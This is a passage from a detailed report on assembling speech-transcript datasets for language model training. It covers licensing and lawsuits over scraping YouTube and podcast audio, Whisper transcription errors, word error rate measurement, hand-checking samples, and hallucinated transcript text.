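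Creators can reply that making a video free to watch does not mean giving it away. Many earn money from advertisements, which crawlers bypass, and some now compete with automated channels that use language models to help write their scripts. Tubefilter (2024), a trade publication about online video, notes that creators can no longer remove their videos from datasets that scrapers have already built, which leaves compensation as the realistic remedy.

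Platforms rely on contract, and YouTube's terms forbid downloading and most automated access without permission. In December 2024 YouTube added a setting that lets creators allow outside companies to train on their videos. It is off by default, and creators can allow every company or choose from a list. The owners of any music or clips that YouTube has identified in the video must also agree. A platform can therefore argue that scrapers ignored a legitimate way to ask for permission.

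The platform's position has weaknesses. The setting does not cover training by Google, which owns YouTube, so the restrictions also keep rivals away from material that Google can use. Contract claims over scraping can also fail in the United States. In 2024 a California judge dismissed the social network X's suit against the data company Bright Data, partly because X was trying to control the copying of posts whose copyright belonged to its users. A developer should still follow the terms, because breaking them can lead to blocked accounts and lawsuits, and getting around technical blocks can break a separate law.

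### Licence laundering and the Common Pile

Builders of open datasets try to avoid these disputes by using only recordings whose owners have already allowed reuse. YouTube lets uploaders put a Creative Commons CC BY licence on a video. This licence lets anyone copy and adapt the work, even commercially, if they credit the author. A builder can search for videos with this licence and collect their transcripts automatically.

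The accuracy of a licence label depends on the uploader's honesty. In licence laundering, someone reposts another person's work under an open licence they had no right to grant. For example, someone might upload a television interview and mark it CC BY without the broadcaster's permission. An automated search could then find it, and the transcript could enter an "open" dataset that other developers trust. Under US law, believing the label is no defence to infringement, although it can reduce the damages.

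When Kandpal and colleagues built the Common Pile, they included only sources where they were confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence. They therefore left out YouTube Commons, a large collection of CC BY transcripts. For YouTube, they used only about 2,000 hand-picked channels.

This excluded a lot of material. YouTube Commons covers about 360 times as many channels, and many of the excluded uploaders probably did own their videos. At five minutes per channel, one person working full-time could check 2,000 channels in about a month, but checking all of those in YouTube Commons would take about 30 years. Hand-checking also seems likely to favour universities, public bodies and established presenters, whose ownership is easy to confirm, over individuals recording on a phone. A builder could measure this bias by checking a random few hundred of the excluded channels and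 comparing their speakers and topics with those of the accepted ones.

Videos from a channel that has been checked can still contain material that isn't cleared for use. Kandpal and colleagues warn that their data may include works openly licensed by people who didn't hold the rights, that openly licensed documents can quote work of unclear status, and that owners may have changed their licences since the data was collected in late 2024. They also point out that the open licence on a large web dataset such as FineWeb applies to the compilation, while the author of each document keeps the copyright in it. The same could be true of an "open" dataset of transcripts.

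They also concede that an open licence does not necessarily mean the owner had model training in mind, but they answer that most such licences allow use in all media and formats, including ones invented later. That is a good answer on copyright but a less convincing account of what people wanted, because a lecturer who chose CC BY in 2012 may have been thinking of other teachers. The licence also requires credit, which is easy to give in a published dataset but hard to give for a model's output, because tracing output back to the texts that influenced it is still a research problem. The host's licence cannot waive a guest's privacy rights.

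The approach has produced usable models. Kandpal and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion parameters each, and both performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and 2 models of similar size and computing budget. Those Llama models date from 2023, so the result is weak evidence that open text would be enough for a leading model today. But a creator can check whether the dataset includes a particular video, which is impossible with the transcripts used to train a commercial model.

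### The lawsuit about transcripts

Millette v. OpenAI is the American case most directly about transcription. David Millette, who had held a YouTube account since 2009, sued in August 2024, several months after the New York Times report on OpenAI's use of YouTube. His complaint alleged "surreptitious, non-consensual transcription of millions of YouTube users’ videos", as quoted in MLex's *Litigation over YouTube user claims around transcribing videos to train AI*. Tubefilter reported that he wanted $5 million for himself and other creators.

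Millette first sued only under state laws against unjust enrichment and unfair competition. OpenAI called the suit a "carbon copy" of claims that courts had already thrown out, according to Law360's *Millette v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*. Millette then added a second plaintiff, Ruslana Petryazhna, and a federal copyright claim. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the three state-law claims, arguing that the Copyright Act overrides them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Gets State Claims Cut From YouTubers' Copyright Lawsuit* (2025). The plaintiffs did not oppose the request, and Judge Edward Davila permanently dismissed those claims on 24 March 2025.

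Only the copyright claim remained. In April 2025 the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation moved the case to Judge Sidney Stein in New York, who was handling most of the other copyright suits against OpenAI. Its *Transfer Order* (2025) confirms that the claim concerns the use of video transcripts to train language models. The following month, the parties' *Joint Initial Case Management Conference Statement* (2025) reported that Millette's lawyers had agreed to pause the claim. By then the plaintiffs had dropped parallel suits against Nvidia and Google.

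Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026) still included the case on its map of pending suits published on 31 August 2026. More than two years after Millette sued, there is no reported ruling on the copyright claim, so the case has not resolved whether a developer may transcribe people's videos without permission.

Suits by authors and newspapers before the same judge may indirectly provide an answer. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports that the New York Times, OpenAI and Microsoft all filed arguments on 4 September, seeking a favourable ruling before a possible trial. OpenAI filed a similar motion against the book authors that day. According to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026), final written replies were due on 6 November, and Judge Stein had not scheduled a hearing when he set that deadline.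 If he accepts fair use for books and articles, Millette's remaining claim will be much harder to win.

### The suits about getting the file

Other YouTubers have instead relied on Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (1998), which forbids anyone to "circumvent" a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. Circumventing the measure is itself the violation, whatever the person does with the file afterwards.

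This route has several advantages for creators. They can bring a circumvention claim without registering their copyright. The owner of an American work must register before suing for infringement, and most people who post videos probably never do. Creators also argue that fair use is no defence to a circumvention claim. And the law allows damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, so a million unlawful downloads would cost at least $200 million.

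Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026) counted seven such suits filed by April 2026 by Ted Entertainment, the company behind the h3h3 Productions channel. Judges have now let three of them go ahead, along with a separate proposed class action against the video company Runway.

| Defendant | Judge | Date | What the company allegedly trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snap | André Birotte Jr. | 19 August 2026 | Models that make videos from text or images |
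| ByteDance | Jacqueline Scott Corley | 2 October 2026 | Video generators, including MagicVideo |
| Apple | Richard Seeborg | 9 October 2026 | Text-to-video models |
| Runway | A federal judge in New York | By early November 2026 | Video generators |

MediaPost reported three of these rulings in *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle*, *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* and *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (all 2026), and Law360 reported the fourth in *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*. All four suits concern video generators, so none of the judges had to consider transcripts. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation. None of the four companies has been found liable. Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reports that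 the judge in that case found it plausible that the company got around "at least some" of YouTube's protections.

Ted Entertainment's suit against OpenAI is less advanced. The company filed it on 3 April 2026 over Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and Judge Beth Labson Freeman is due to hear OpenAI's motion to dismiss on 17 December. The fullest account of the arguments is Ted Entertainment's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2026), which is of course one side's version. It lists five protections:

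- a "rolling cipher", a calculation that software must perform before YouTube delivers the data
- blocks and speed limits on internet addresses that make too many requests
- temporary file addresses that work only for one viewing session
- CAPTCHA tests to check that the visitor is human
- cryptographic tokens to show that a request comes from an approved player

OpenAI first argues that nothing controls access to the videos, because the creators let everyone watch them. Ted Entertainment replies that the protections also run during ordinary viewing, and that permission to stream a video through YouTube's player is not permission to obtain the file. According to Ted Entertainment's brief, Judge Birotte accepted in the Snap case that public viewing does not remove the access controls, and found the claim plausible for all five. OpenAI may do better once there is technical evidence. A viewer's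 browser receives the sound and picture, so watching a video differs less from fetching its data than the brief suggests.

OpenAI also argues that the protections only prevent copying. This matters because the law bans trafficking in tools that defeat copy controls but not using them, as Loeb & Loeb's *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs Inc* (2026) explains. Apple appears to have made the same argument when it told the court that creators had sued under the wrong part of the law. Ted Entertainment answers that one measure can control both access and copying. Finally, OpenAI argues that the complaint fails to show that the protections were in place when OpenAI collected the videos. That could matter for older datasets, since YouTube has added protections over time.

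Amazon, which faces a parallel suit over its Nova Reel video generator, has challenged the evidence instead, arguing that the plaintiffs have failed to link the company to particular datasets (Law360, *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'*).

### Audio taken for transcription

The circumvention theory would probably apply to a developer who used a downloading tool to take audio from YouTube and then transcribed it. The legal test does not depend on whether the file is later used to train a video generator or is transcribed, and a developer who keeps only the soundtrack still has to get it from YouTube's servers.

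Cases about music support this. In *Order and Opinion Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, Hellerstein (2026) let record companies pursue a circumvention claim against Udio, which makes an AI music generator. Ted Entertainment's brief describes two August rulings in Massachusetts that found similar claims against Udio's rival Suno plausible. One involved allegations that Suno had used the downloading programs YT-DL and YT-DLP to get past the rolling cipher. These rulings are also preliminary, but they concern sound taken from YouTube, so they are much closer to transcription than a case about a video generator is.

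The circumvention theory does not cover a developer who downloads podcasts from their public feeds. Most podcasts have such a feed, with a direct link to each audio file, and following the link as any podcast app does bypasses no technical protection. A written request to stay away is not a technical protection either. In December 2025 Judge Stein dismissed a circumvention claim by the publisher Ziff Davis because robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages of a website to avoid, does not control access (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim*, 2025). If a developer takes captions and never downloads the audio, a plaintiff would have to show that a technical protection controlled access to the caption file.

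A developer that hires someone else to do the downloading may still be liable for circumvention. In Reddit's suit against the scraping company SerpApi and the search company Perplexity, the judge found it plausible that Perplexity was itself a circumventor, partly because it set the parameters for the scraping. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) notes that appeals courts disagree about whether circumvention must have some connection to copyright infringement. If it must, fair use could become relevant again, and a developer with a good fair use case for its transcripts would have a much better defence.

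An open licence on the video probably helps too, because the law forbids circumvention only when the copyright owner hasn't authorised it. But a laundered licence doesn't give that authority, and even a genuine one does not change the developer's contract with YouTube.

The method of collection may therefore matter more legally than the transcription. The same interview could be fairly safe to transcribe from the show's own feed but risky to download from YouTube. This gives developers a reason to prefer podcasts to online video, which would change the mix of speakers in the ways already described.

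### Deciding about a file

The questions below start with those that rule out the most files. This working procedure does not replace a lawyer in each country where the developer operates.

1. Ask how the file will reach you. If the method gets around a technical block, stop unless both the platform and the copyright owner have agreed.
2. Find out who made the recording. Look for evidence outside the upload page, such as a link from the maker's own website. If the only evidence is a licence label, leave the file out.
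3. Name the permission you rely on: a signed agreement, an open licence, YouTube's training setting with your company selected, the EU mining exception, or fair use. Exclude licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation if your plans involve either. If you rely on fair use, have a lawyer write down why.
4. For the EU exception, check for reservations in the site's terms, its robots.txt file and the recording's metadata, and save what you find with the date.
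5. Listen for people who did not choose to be there. Cut callers, children and private details about third parties, or remove the names. Don't keep voice profiles after diarization.
6. Cut music and borrowed clips before transcription.
7. Give speakers and owners an address for objections, and remove their transcripts before the next training run. Tell them plainly that you cannot easily remove what an existing model has learned.
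8. Count the hours you reject at each step by language, topic and type of speaker. If the rights check removes most of the independent creators, ask some of them for permission.

A developer who buys transcripts should ask the seller for the same information. The record for one file might look like this:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Source and date | Show's public feed, 3 March 2026 |
| Method | Direct download, no login or block |
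| Maker, with evidence | University physics department, feed linked from its website |
| Permission | CC BY, with a saved copy of the licence page |
| Reservations | None in the terms, robots.txt or metadata on that date |
| Other voices | One guest with a signed release, two callers cut |
| Music and clips | Theme song cut from first 20 seconds |
| Objections | None so far |
| Use | Names of the dataset version and every model trained on it |

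## Transcribing the audio and measuring the errors

Many videos already have captions, so a developer with usable recordings must first decide whether to transcribe them again.

Captions take almost no computation to process, and a creator who writes them will probably spell the guests' names correctly. But a developer often can't tell who wrote them. In *Granary*, Koluguri, Sekoyan and colleagues (2025) describe producing 643,000 hours of transcribed speech in 25 European languages. Much of their audio came from YouTube collections with captions, but they found the captions often unreliable. Even captions marked as manual had not necessarily been checked by a person, so the researchers transcribed the audio again with Whisper.

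A new transcript isn't always much more accurate than the existing captions. *Lost in Transcription* (2026) reports average word error rates of 19% for YouTube's captions and 18% for Whisper on four videos by people with non-standard American accents. But automatic captions lack structure. Language Log's *Name-transcription slop* (2025) criticizes YouTube for not trying to divide its transcripts into phrases or mark who is speaking.

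### Cutting the audio

Whisper transcribes a long recording in 30-second windows. Along with the words, it predicts when each phrase starts and ends, and it begins the next window where the last complete phrase ended. If a predicted time is wrong, the next window starts in the wrong place and words can go missing. Radford and colleagues list missing words at the start or end of a segment among the errors that persisted in larger models.

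Koluguri and colleagues cite a transcript from an earlier dataset that stops when a parliamentary speaker thanks the audience, leaving out the chair closing the debate. They reduced such omissions by running Silero, a voice activity detector, and keeping an extra 400 milliseconds around each stretch of speech.

The same detector, Silero, can also remove speech. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) ran the same recordings through eleven speech recognition systems and sorted the errors by type. Whisper's word error rate on 16 whispered messages was 10.1% when it received all of the audio, but 51.4% when Silero first removed what it judged to be silence. Most of the increase came from missing words. With another detector, TEN, the rate was 10.7%. Recordings of 107 other people whispering showed the same pattern, with error rates of 11.5% for all of the audio, 38.3%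 with Silero and 14.4% with TEN.

Members of parliament speak into microphones and rarely whisper, so both findings can be right. A developer whose recordings include whispering or people far from the microphone should test the detector on those recordings before using it to discard any audio.

### Turning sound into words

Whisper represents each window of audio as a grid of 3,000 time steps by 80 frequency bands, and the encoder halves the time steps to 1,500. This grid still contains much of the speaker's tone of voice. The decoder leaves most of it out of the transcript, because it learned to produce only what the training transcripts contained, which was mainly words.

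The decoder first predicts which language it is hearing. For each token of the transcript, it then estimates

P(next token | the sound, the tokens so far)

and, in the simplest setting, picks the most likely token. A more careful setting, called beam search, keeps several possible transcripts going and chooses the one with the best overall score.

The effect is similar to multiplying how well a word fits the sound by how often it appears in such a context. Suppose the sound fits "Micah" four times as well as "Michael", but "Michael" is 100 times as common in the training transcripts. The odds are then 25 to 1 in favour of "Michael". Whisper doesn't calculate the two parts separately, but its training pushes it toward the same answer. YouTube seems to have made this mistake in its transcript of the radio show *On the Media*, where Language Log found the name Micah Loewinger written as "Michael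 Owinger".

Larger models make fewer mistakes, but the gains shrink as size increases. *OLMoASR* (Ngo, Deitke and colleagues, 2025) tested Whisper on seven sets of long English recordings. The smallest English-only version, with 39 million parameters, had an average word error rate of 16.6%. A version about six times as large had 11.2%, and the third edition of the largest model, about six times the size of that one, had 9.8%. A small model is therefore reasonable for a rough survey of what a collection contains, but harder to justify for producing text that a language model will learn from.

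A simpler decoder can also save computation. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) predicts tokens in parallel from the encoder's output, which makes it much faster but usually less accurate than a decoder that writes one token at a time. Its mistakes may also be easier to spot, because a decoder that relies less on context is more likely to produce a misspelling than a fluent wrong word.

### The transcripts that recognizers learn from

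A recognizer learns which words are likely from its training transcripts. Radford and colleagues collected Whisper's transcripts from the internet, removed suspected machine transcripts and near-duplicates, and checked that the language of the text matched the language of the audio. After training an early model, they ranked their sources by error rate and size and inspected the worst ones by hand. Many of these transcripts were incomplete or misaligned with the audio, and some were machine captions that the earlier filters had missed.

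The filtering was still light for so much data. *Improving Large-Scale Weakly Supervised ASR by Filtering and Selection* (2026) points out that such collections contain misspellings, missing words and text that nobody spoke, and that OpenAI trained Whisper on most of what it had collected.

OpenAI did not release the transcripts, so Ngo and colleagues built an open equivalent. They started with 3 million hours of English audio and 17 million transcripts, and filtered these down to 1 million hours. To test the filters, they trained the smallest version of their recognizer on data filtered in different ways and measured its average error on 14 sets of short recordings.

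| Filter on the training transcripts | Hours left | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language check only | 2.01 million | 37.2% |
| Drop transcripts mostly in capitals or mostly in lower case | 1.37 million | 32.4% |
| Drop transcripts with repeated lines | 1.21 million | 22.7% |
| Drop repeated lines and mostly capitals | 1.14 million | 21.9% |
| Drop repeated lines, mostly capitals and mostly lower case | 0.94 million | 22.6% |
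| Drop transcripts that differ too much from a machine transcript | 0.91 million | 20.7% |

Repeated lines, a common flaw in machine captions, did far more damage than odd capitalization. Once the repeats were removed, dropping lower-case transcripts didn't help. The last filter compares each uploaded transcript with one that an older recognizer made from the same audio, and removes the pair if the two differ too much. It worked well, but it could remove a perfect human transcript of someone whose speech the older recognizer couldn't transcribe accurately.

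A speech recognition model can learn unwanted behavior even from good transcripts. Many of the transcripts used to train Whisper included the speaker's name, so early versions often guessed speakers' names, almost always wrongly. Radford and colleagues fixed this by briefly training the model further on transcripts without names. People who write captions also tend to leave out "um" and false starts, which is probably why Whisper usually omits them too.

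Names that are rare in the training data are harder to get right. *Who Are We Talking About?* (2022) tested systems that transcribed or translated speeches in the European Parliament. The systems got 33% of British people's names right and 24% of other people's, and the British names were more than twice as common in the training data. One system turned "Jensen" into "Youngsen". Recognizers have improved a lot since then, but they still have to guess the spelling of names that are rare or missing in their training data.

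### Punctuation, tidying and speaker labels

Whisper predicts punctuation along with the words, while some other recognizers leave it out. Koluguri and colleagues had a language model correct Whisper's punctuation and capitalization, and kept the original whenever the new version differed by more than 5% of its characters. This limit prevents extensive rewriting but still allows small edits that change the meaning, such as deleting "not" and a space from a 100-character passage, which is a 4% change. A safer rule would accept the new version only if its words were identical to the original's, ignoring punctuation and capitals.

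The developer must also choose how closely the text follows the speech. Suppose a podcast host asks, "So the, um, the launch went well?" The guest answers sarcastically, "Oh, it went great. We, we lost the server twice," and the host exclaims "No!" just before the guest says "twice". Five transcripts of this might look like this:

| Style | Transcript |
|---|---|
| Verbatim, with labels and notes | Host: So the, um, the launch went well? Guest (sarcastic): Oh, it went great. We, we lost the server (Host, overlapping: No!) twice. |
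| Verbatim, with labels | Speaker 1: So the, um, the launch went well? Speaker 2: Oh, it went great. We, we lost the server twice. Speaker 1: No! |
| Tidied, with labels | Speaker 1: So the launch went well? Speaker 2: It went great. We lost the server twice. |
| Tidied, in one block | So the launch went well? It went great. We lost the server twice. |
| No punctuation, in one block | so the launch went well it went great we lost the server no twice |

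When a transcript doesn't mark sarcasm, the reader has to infer it from context. In *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) used speech from television and podcasts to estimate how much a listener learns from sound and from words. For sarcasm and emotion, the sound carried more than ten times as much information as the text alone. It added less for identifying questions, which are often clear from the wording.

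The second transcript moves the host's interruption to the end, and the tidied versions drop it. In the last version, "no twice" looks like the guest correcting herself. Without speaker labels, a debate can also look like one person's confused opinion, so labels are worth having for anything with more than one speaker.

Diarization can assign words to the wrong person, though, and attaching real names is harder still. *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) used a language model to name the speakers in meeting transcripts and compared its results with a research assistant's. Of the last names the model found, 78% were right, and it found 84% of the last names the assistant had identified. For most training text, the labels "speaker 1" and "speaker 2" are enough, and an error in them doesn't attribute words to a named person who never said them.

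Tidying makes the text shorter and easier to read, but it can remove the hesitations and self-corrections that make conversation useful as training data. It also makes accuracy hard to define. Mansoor and colleagues had one person read 106 scripted messages aloud, and the reader departed from the script by 453 words out of 10,776. They then scored each system against both the script and the words spoken. In the quiet recordings, Gemini's tidying mode lowered its error rate against the script from 6.9% to 3.9% but raised its error rate against the words spoken from 3.7% to 4.6%. A developer who has the storage should keep the verbatim version, because software can tidy it later but can't restore what tidying has removed.

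### Counting the errors

To calculate the word error rate, scoring software lines up the machine transcript with a correct one, called the reference, using as few changes as possible. If those changes are S substitutions, D deletions and I insertions, and the reference has N words, then

WER = (S + D + I) / N

The rate can exceed 100%, because a recognizer can insert any number of extra words. Take the eight-word reference "she did not take the fifteen milligram dose":

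| Machine transcript | Errors | WER | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| she did take the fifty milligram dose | "not" deleted, "fifteen" replaced by "fifty" | 2/8 = 25% | Reversed, with the wrong dose |
| she did not take a fifteen milligrams dose | "the" replaced by "a", "milligram" by "milligrams" | 2/8 = 25% | Unchanged |
| she did not take the 15 mg dose | "fifteen" replaced by "15", "milligram" by "mg" | 2/8 = 25% | Unchanged |

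The third transcript has no real mistakes. To avoid penalizing such differences, most benchmarks first standardize both texts by removing punctuation, capitals and filler words and writing numbers in the same way. When Radford and colleagues did this, the error rate on some datasets fell by up to half. Published rates therefore don't measure how well a recognizer punctuates or whether it keeps filler words. They are also hard to compare unless the same software standardized the text.

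Several alternatives count only the words that matter most. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) measures the share of names and technical terms that contain any mistake. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (2026) counts errors in sums of money separately. Others, such as the one in *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026), use a language model to judge whether each sentence kept its meaning. This would catch the reversed sentence above, but the language model can make mistakes too.

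### Errors that the average hides

Mansoor and colleagues give the clearest recent evidence that recognizers with similar word error rates on ordinary speech can perform very differently on other speech. On ordinary English in a quiet room, Zoom's recognizer and OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe had error rates of 7.4% and 7.3%. On whispered English, the rates were 34.7% and 8.8%, because Zoom's recognizer left out 28% of the words and OpenAI's left out about 1%.

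The study has limits as a guide to pretraining data. Most of its English came from one person reading aloud, and the systems transcribed live audio, whereas a developer preparing training text can process whole files. The researchers also work for a company that sells dictation software. But they released the code and transcripts, and the whispering result largely held up with the 107 other speakers.

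**Missing words** are hard to notice because the remaining text can still read well. Both AssemblyAI systems in the study cut at least the last three words from 4 of the 16 whispered messages. *REFRAMED* (2026) tested transcription of the narration that describes films to blind people, and one recognizer had a word error rate of 22.3%, with omissions accounting for 18.8 points of it. Koluguri and colleagues discarded segments with unusually few characters per second, which is a good way to find long gaps but won't detect a missing "not".

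**Names** are so rare that errors in them barely affect the average word error rate. In Mansoor and colleagues' messages, 183 of the 10,776 words belonged to names. Deepgram's system got 81% of these right, compared with 91% of other words, but the gap added only about 0.2 points to its word error rate. But for Swiss German, *Swiss Parliaments Corpus Re-Imagined (SPC_R)* (2025) reports that most Whisper errors that make a transcript harder to understand now involve names.

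**Rare terms and numbers** cause similar trouble. *OSynth* (2026) examined meeting transcripts and found that names, numbers and technical terms accounted for about two thirds of the differences from the reference. Giving the recognizer a list of the company's jargon helped it get terms such as "ARCBUS" right. The list helped much less with numbers, because a list of terms contains few of them.

A developer could give the recognizer the names in a podcast's title and description. Whisper accepts earlier text as context, though this can increase errors. When Radford and colleagues gave it the transcript of the previous window, the average error on long recordings fell from 10.2% to 10.0%, but on segments from a late-night comedy show it rose from 4.6% to 6.2%.

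**Negations** are short and easy to lose, and losing one can reverse a sentence. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, ran Whisper on 272 practice consultations between clinicians and actors playing patients. Even with clean audio, 19% of the transcripts got at least one medically relevant negation wrong. The team then added mild background noise, which raised the word error rate by only 0.71 points. But when a language model wrote medical notes from the transcripts, the share of notes that another model judged unsafe rose from 13.6% to 27.2%. In one noisy transcript, the three or four flights of stairs a patient could climb became "three or four steps", and in another, two hours of pain became two days.

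Medical notes are a demanding test of transcription. A language model won't learn incorrect medical information from a single missing "not", but it could if the same mistake keeps happening.

### Random and consistent errors

A language model learns roughly how often each word follows a given context. Suppose 1,000 podcast episodes mention the same person, and the recognizer misspells the name in 300 of them, in 30 different ways. The correct spelling appears in 700 episodes and each wrong one in about 10, so a model that picks the most likely spelling will still get it right. If the recognizer instead makes the same mistake in 600 episodes, the correct spelling appears in only 400, and the model will probably learn the wrong one.

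More generally, suppose a share *e* of the mentions are wrong, spread evenly over *k* misspellings. The correct spelling stays the most common as long as

*e* < *k* / (*k* + 1)

If a name is always misspelled the same way, the correct spelling stops being the most common once more than half of the mentions are wrong. With errors split evenly among 30 misspellings, this happens only when more than about 97% of mentions are wrong. Random errors still lower the probability the model gives the correct spelling, but adding more transcripts doesn't make any one misspelling the most likely.

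Consistent errors don't cancel out, and transcribing more episodes with the same recognizer repeats them. The same applies to any mistake that is more common in one direction than the other. If a recognizer drops "not" more often than it inserts it, the corpus will contain too few negations, however large it gets.

If a transcription model consistently misspells a senator's name, correct spellings on the web can easily outnumber the misspelling, but they probably won't if the name is that of a local band people rarely write about.

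Consistent errors are easier to repair, though. Once someone notices that a recognizer always misspells a presenter's name, a single search and replace fixes every episode. Transcribing a sample with a second, unrelated recognizer helps find these errors because the two will often disagree, but it won't reveal mistakes that both make.

### Error rates on long recordings

Hugging Face's Open ASR Leaderboard compares speech recognizers on the same recordings. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the results as of March 2026. The long English recordings are company earnings calls, TED talks and interviews, so most of the speech is at least partly unscripted. The leaderboard also lists how many hours of audio each open model transcribes per hour on one Nvidia A100 chip, which can be used to calculate the computing needed to transcribe a million hours.

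| Recognizer | WER on long English recordings | Chip-hours for 1 million hours of audio |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 (closed) | 7.3% | Not published |
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | 9.7% | 2,400 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 10.7% | 1,000 |
| Whisper large-v3 turbo | 11.0% | 6,800 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 11.2% | 14,600 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet CTC 0.6B | 13.7% | 230 |

At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, transcribing a million hours with Whisper large-v3 would cost about $29,000, and Cohere's model would do it more accurately for about $5,000. Both are cheap compared with training a large language model, so a developer has little reason to choose the fastest recognizer if a slower one makes noticeably fewer mistakes. Companies have released newer systems since March, so developers should check the current rankings.

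An error rate of 10% means about 1,000 errors in an hour of continuous speech, or a billion in a million hours. Some of these are differences in style or words that nobody could make out. When Radford and colleagues compared Whisper with professional transcription services on 25 recordings, the best service, which combined people and software, was only 1.15 percentage points more accurate than Whisper. The services that used people alone were more accurate than Whisper by a fraction of a point.

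The type of recording affects the error rate more than the choice among the leading recognizers does. In Ngo and colleagues' tests, Whisper large-v3 had an error rate of 3.2% on TED talks, 8.3% and 10.2% on two collections of videos and podcasts, and 19.4% on interviews with African American speakers. Its error rate was 34.2% on short clips from meetings recorded with a distant microphone. Developers should therefore measure the error rate on their own recordings.

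### Checking a sample by hand

Two people can carry out a useful check in a few days:

1. Divide the corpus into groups that might differ, such as studio podcasts, phone calls and outdoor video. Pick about 120 one-minute clips, with some from every group. Choose them by running time rather than by file, and take them from the original audio, so that the sample includes parts the voice activity detector threw away.
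2. Write down the rules for the reference before starting. Decide whether it will include "um", repeated words and overlapping speech, and how to write numbers.
3. Have one person transcribe each clip without seeing the machine's version, which could influence what they hear. The second person checks the result against the audio and looks up the names.
4. Calculate the word error rate for each group, and report substitutions, deletions and insertions separately. Mark every run of five or more missing words and every ending that lost three or more, which are the cut-offs Mansoor and colleagues use.
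5. Count errors in names, numbers, technical terms and negations separately, each as a share of its own total. At about 170 words a minute, 120 clips contain roughly 20,000 words. If names are as common as in Mansoor and colleagues' messages, that includes about 340 words from names, enough to measure a 10% error rate to within about 3 points, or somewhat less precisely if the errors cluster in a few clips.
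6. Decide which errors change the meaning. For *SMART* (2026), five people judged 300 mismatched passages from each dataset and settled disagreements by majority vote. About 30% of the mismatches mattered. Two people can do the same on a smaller scale and discuss the cases on which they differ.
7. Be careful with zeros. If the checkers find no lost negations among 300, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.
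8. Look for consistent errors in the whole corpus, which a small sample can easily miss. List the most frequent names, group similar spellings, and compare them with the titles and descriptions of the shows. Correct the ones that recur, starting with presenters and regular guests.
9. Repeat the check after changing the recognizer, the voice activity detector or the punctuation model, using the same clips so that any difference comes from the change.

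## Finding and removing text that nobody said

Some of the insertions counted in a word error rate are whole sentences that match nothing in the recording. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) gives examples from sound-effect collections, in which Whisper transcribed a rooster as "i'm the best" and a car horn as "the train is coming up". Hallucinated text is usually fluent and correctly spelled, so someone who has only the transcript may have no reason to doubt it.

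### Why a recognizer writes over silence

Whisper chooses words partly by sound and partly by how common they are in context. If a recording contains only the noise of an air conditioner, no word fits the sound much better than any other, so the choice depends almost entirely on which text is common. The correct transcript is empty, which means the decoder has to stop before it writes a word. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, argues that Whisper is bad at this because it was trained mostly to write fluent text.

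As a safeguard, Whisper discards a window's text if it estimates a high probability that the window contains no speech and the average log probability of the words is low (below −1 by default). A stock phrase can easily fail the second condition. If the decoder gives "thanks" a probability of 0.3, "for" 0.8 and "watching" 0.9, the average is about −0.5, so Whisper keeps the phrase. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov et al., 2026) reports that the first condition often fails too, because the no-speech probability stays low even when nobody is talking.

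The unspoken phrases in Whisper's transcripts probably come from captions. Aparin and colleagues point out that nobody checked Whisper's training data by hand, so it may pair silence, noise or music with unrelated text. Many online videos end with music while a caption thanks the viewer or credits the subtitler. One of the most common unspoken phrases is "subtitles by the amara org community", a credit that people put in captions but rarely say aloud. The unspoken phrases in Russian include the one for "to be continued".

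Loops have a related cause. Each token depends on the tokens before it, so once a sentence has appeared twice, a third copy can be the most likely continuation. Whisper can also pass the end of one window's transcript to the next as context, so a loop can continue from one window to the next. The GDELT Project's *What OpenAI's Whisper Teaches Us* describes an extreme case from a 2011 Ethiopian television news broadcast in Amharic. For most of the last 20 minutes, the first version of Whisper's large model repeated a request to subscribe to "my channel". The third version, large-v3, produced similar false lines for a shorter stretch. Whisper is very inaccurate in Amharic, so this may also have happened during speech it could not recognize.

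Recognizers that depend less on earlier words are less prone to producing text nobody said, though not immune. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) ran Whisper large-v3 on 8,732 short clips of city sounds and got text for 99.97% of them. A CTC recognizer produced text for 13.5%. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied two recognizers with designs unlike Whisper's. Skipping the last block of the encoder changed the output on nearly every recording, while skipping a middle block made little difference. They conclude that the last stage is essential for tying text to sound, but don't claim to have found the whole cause of hallucinated text.

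### How often it happens

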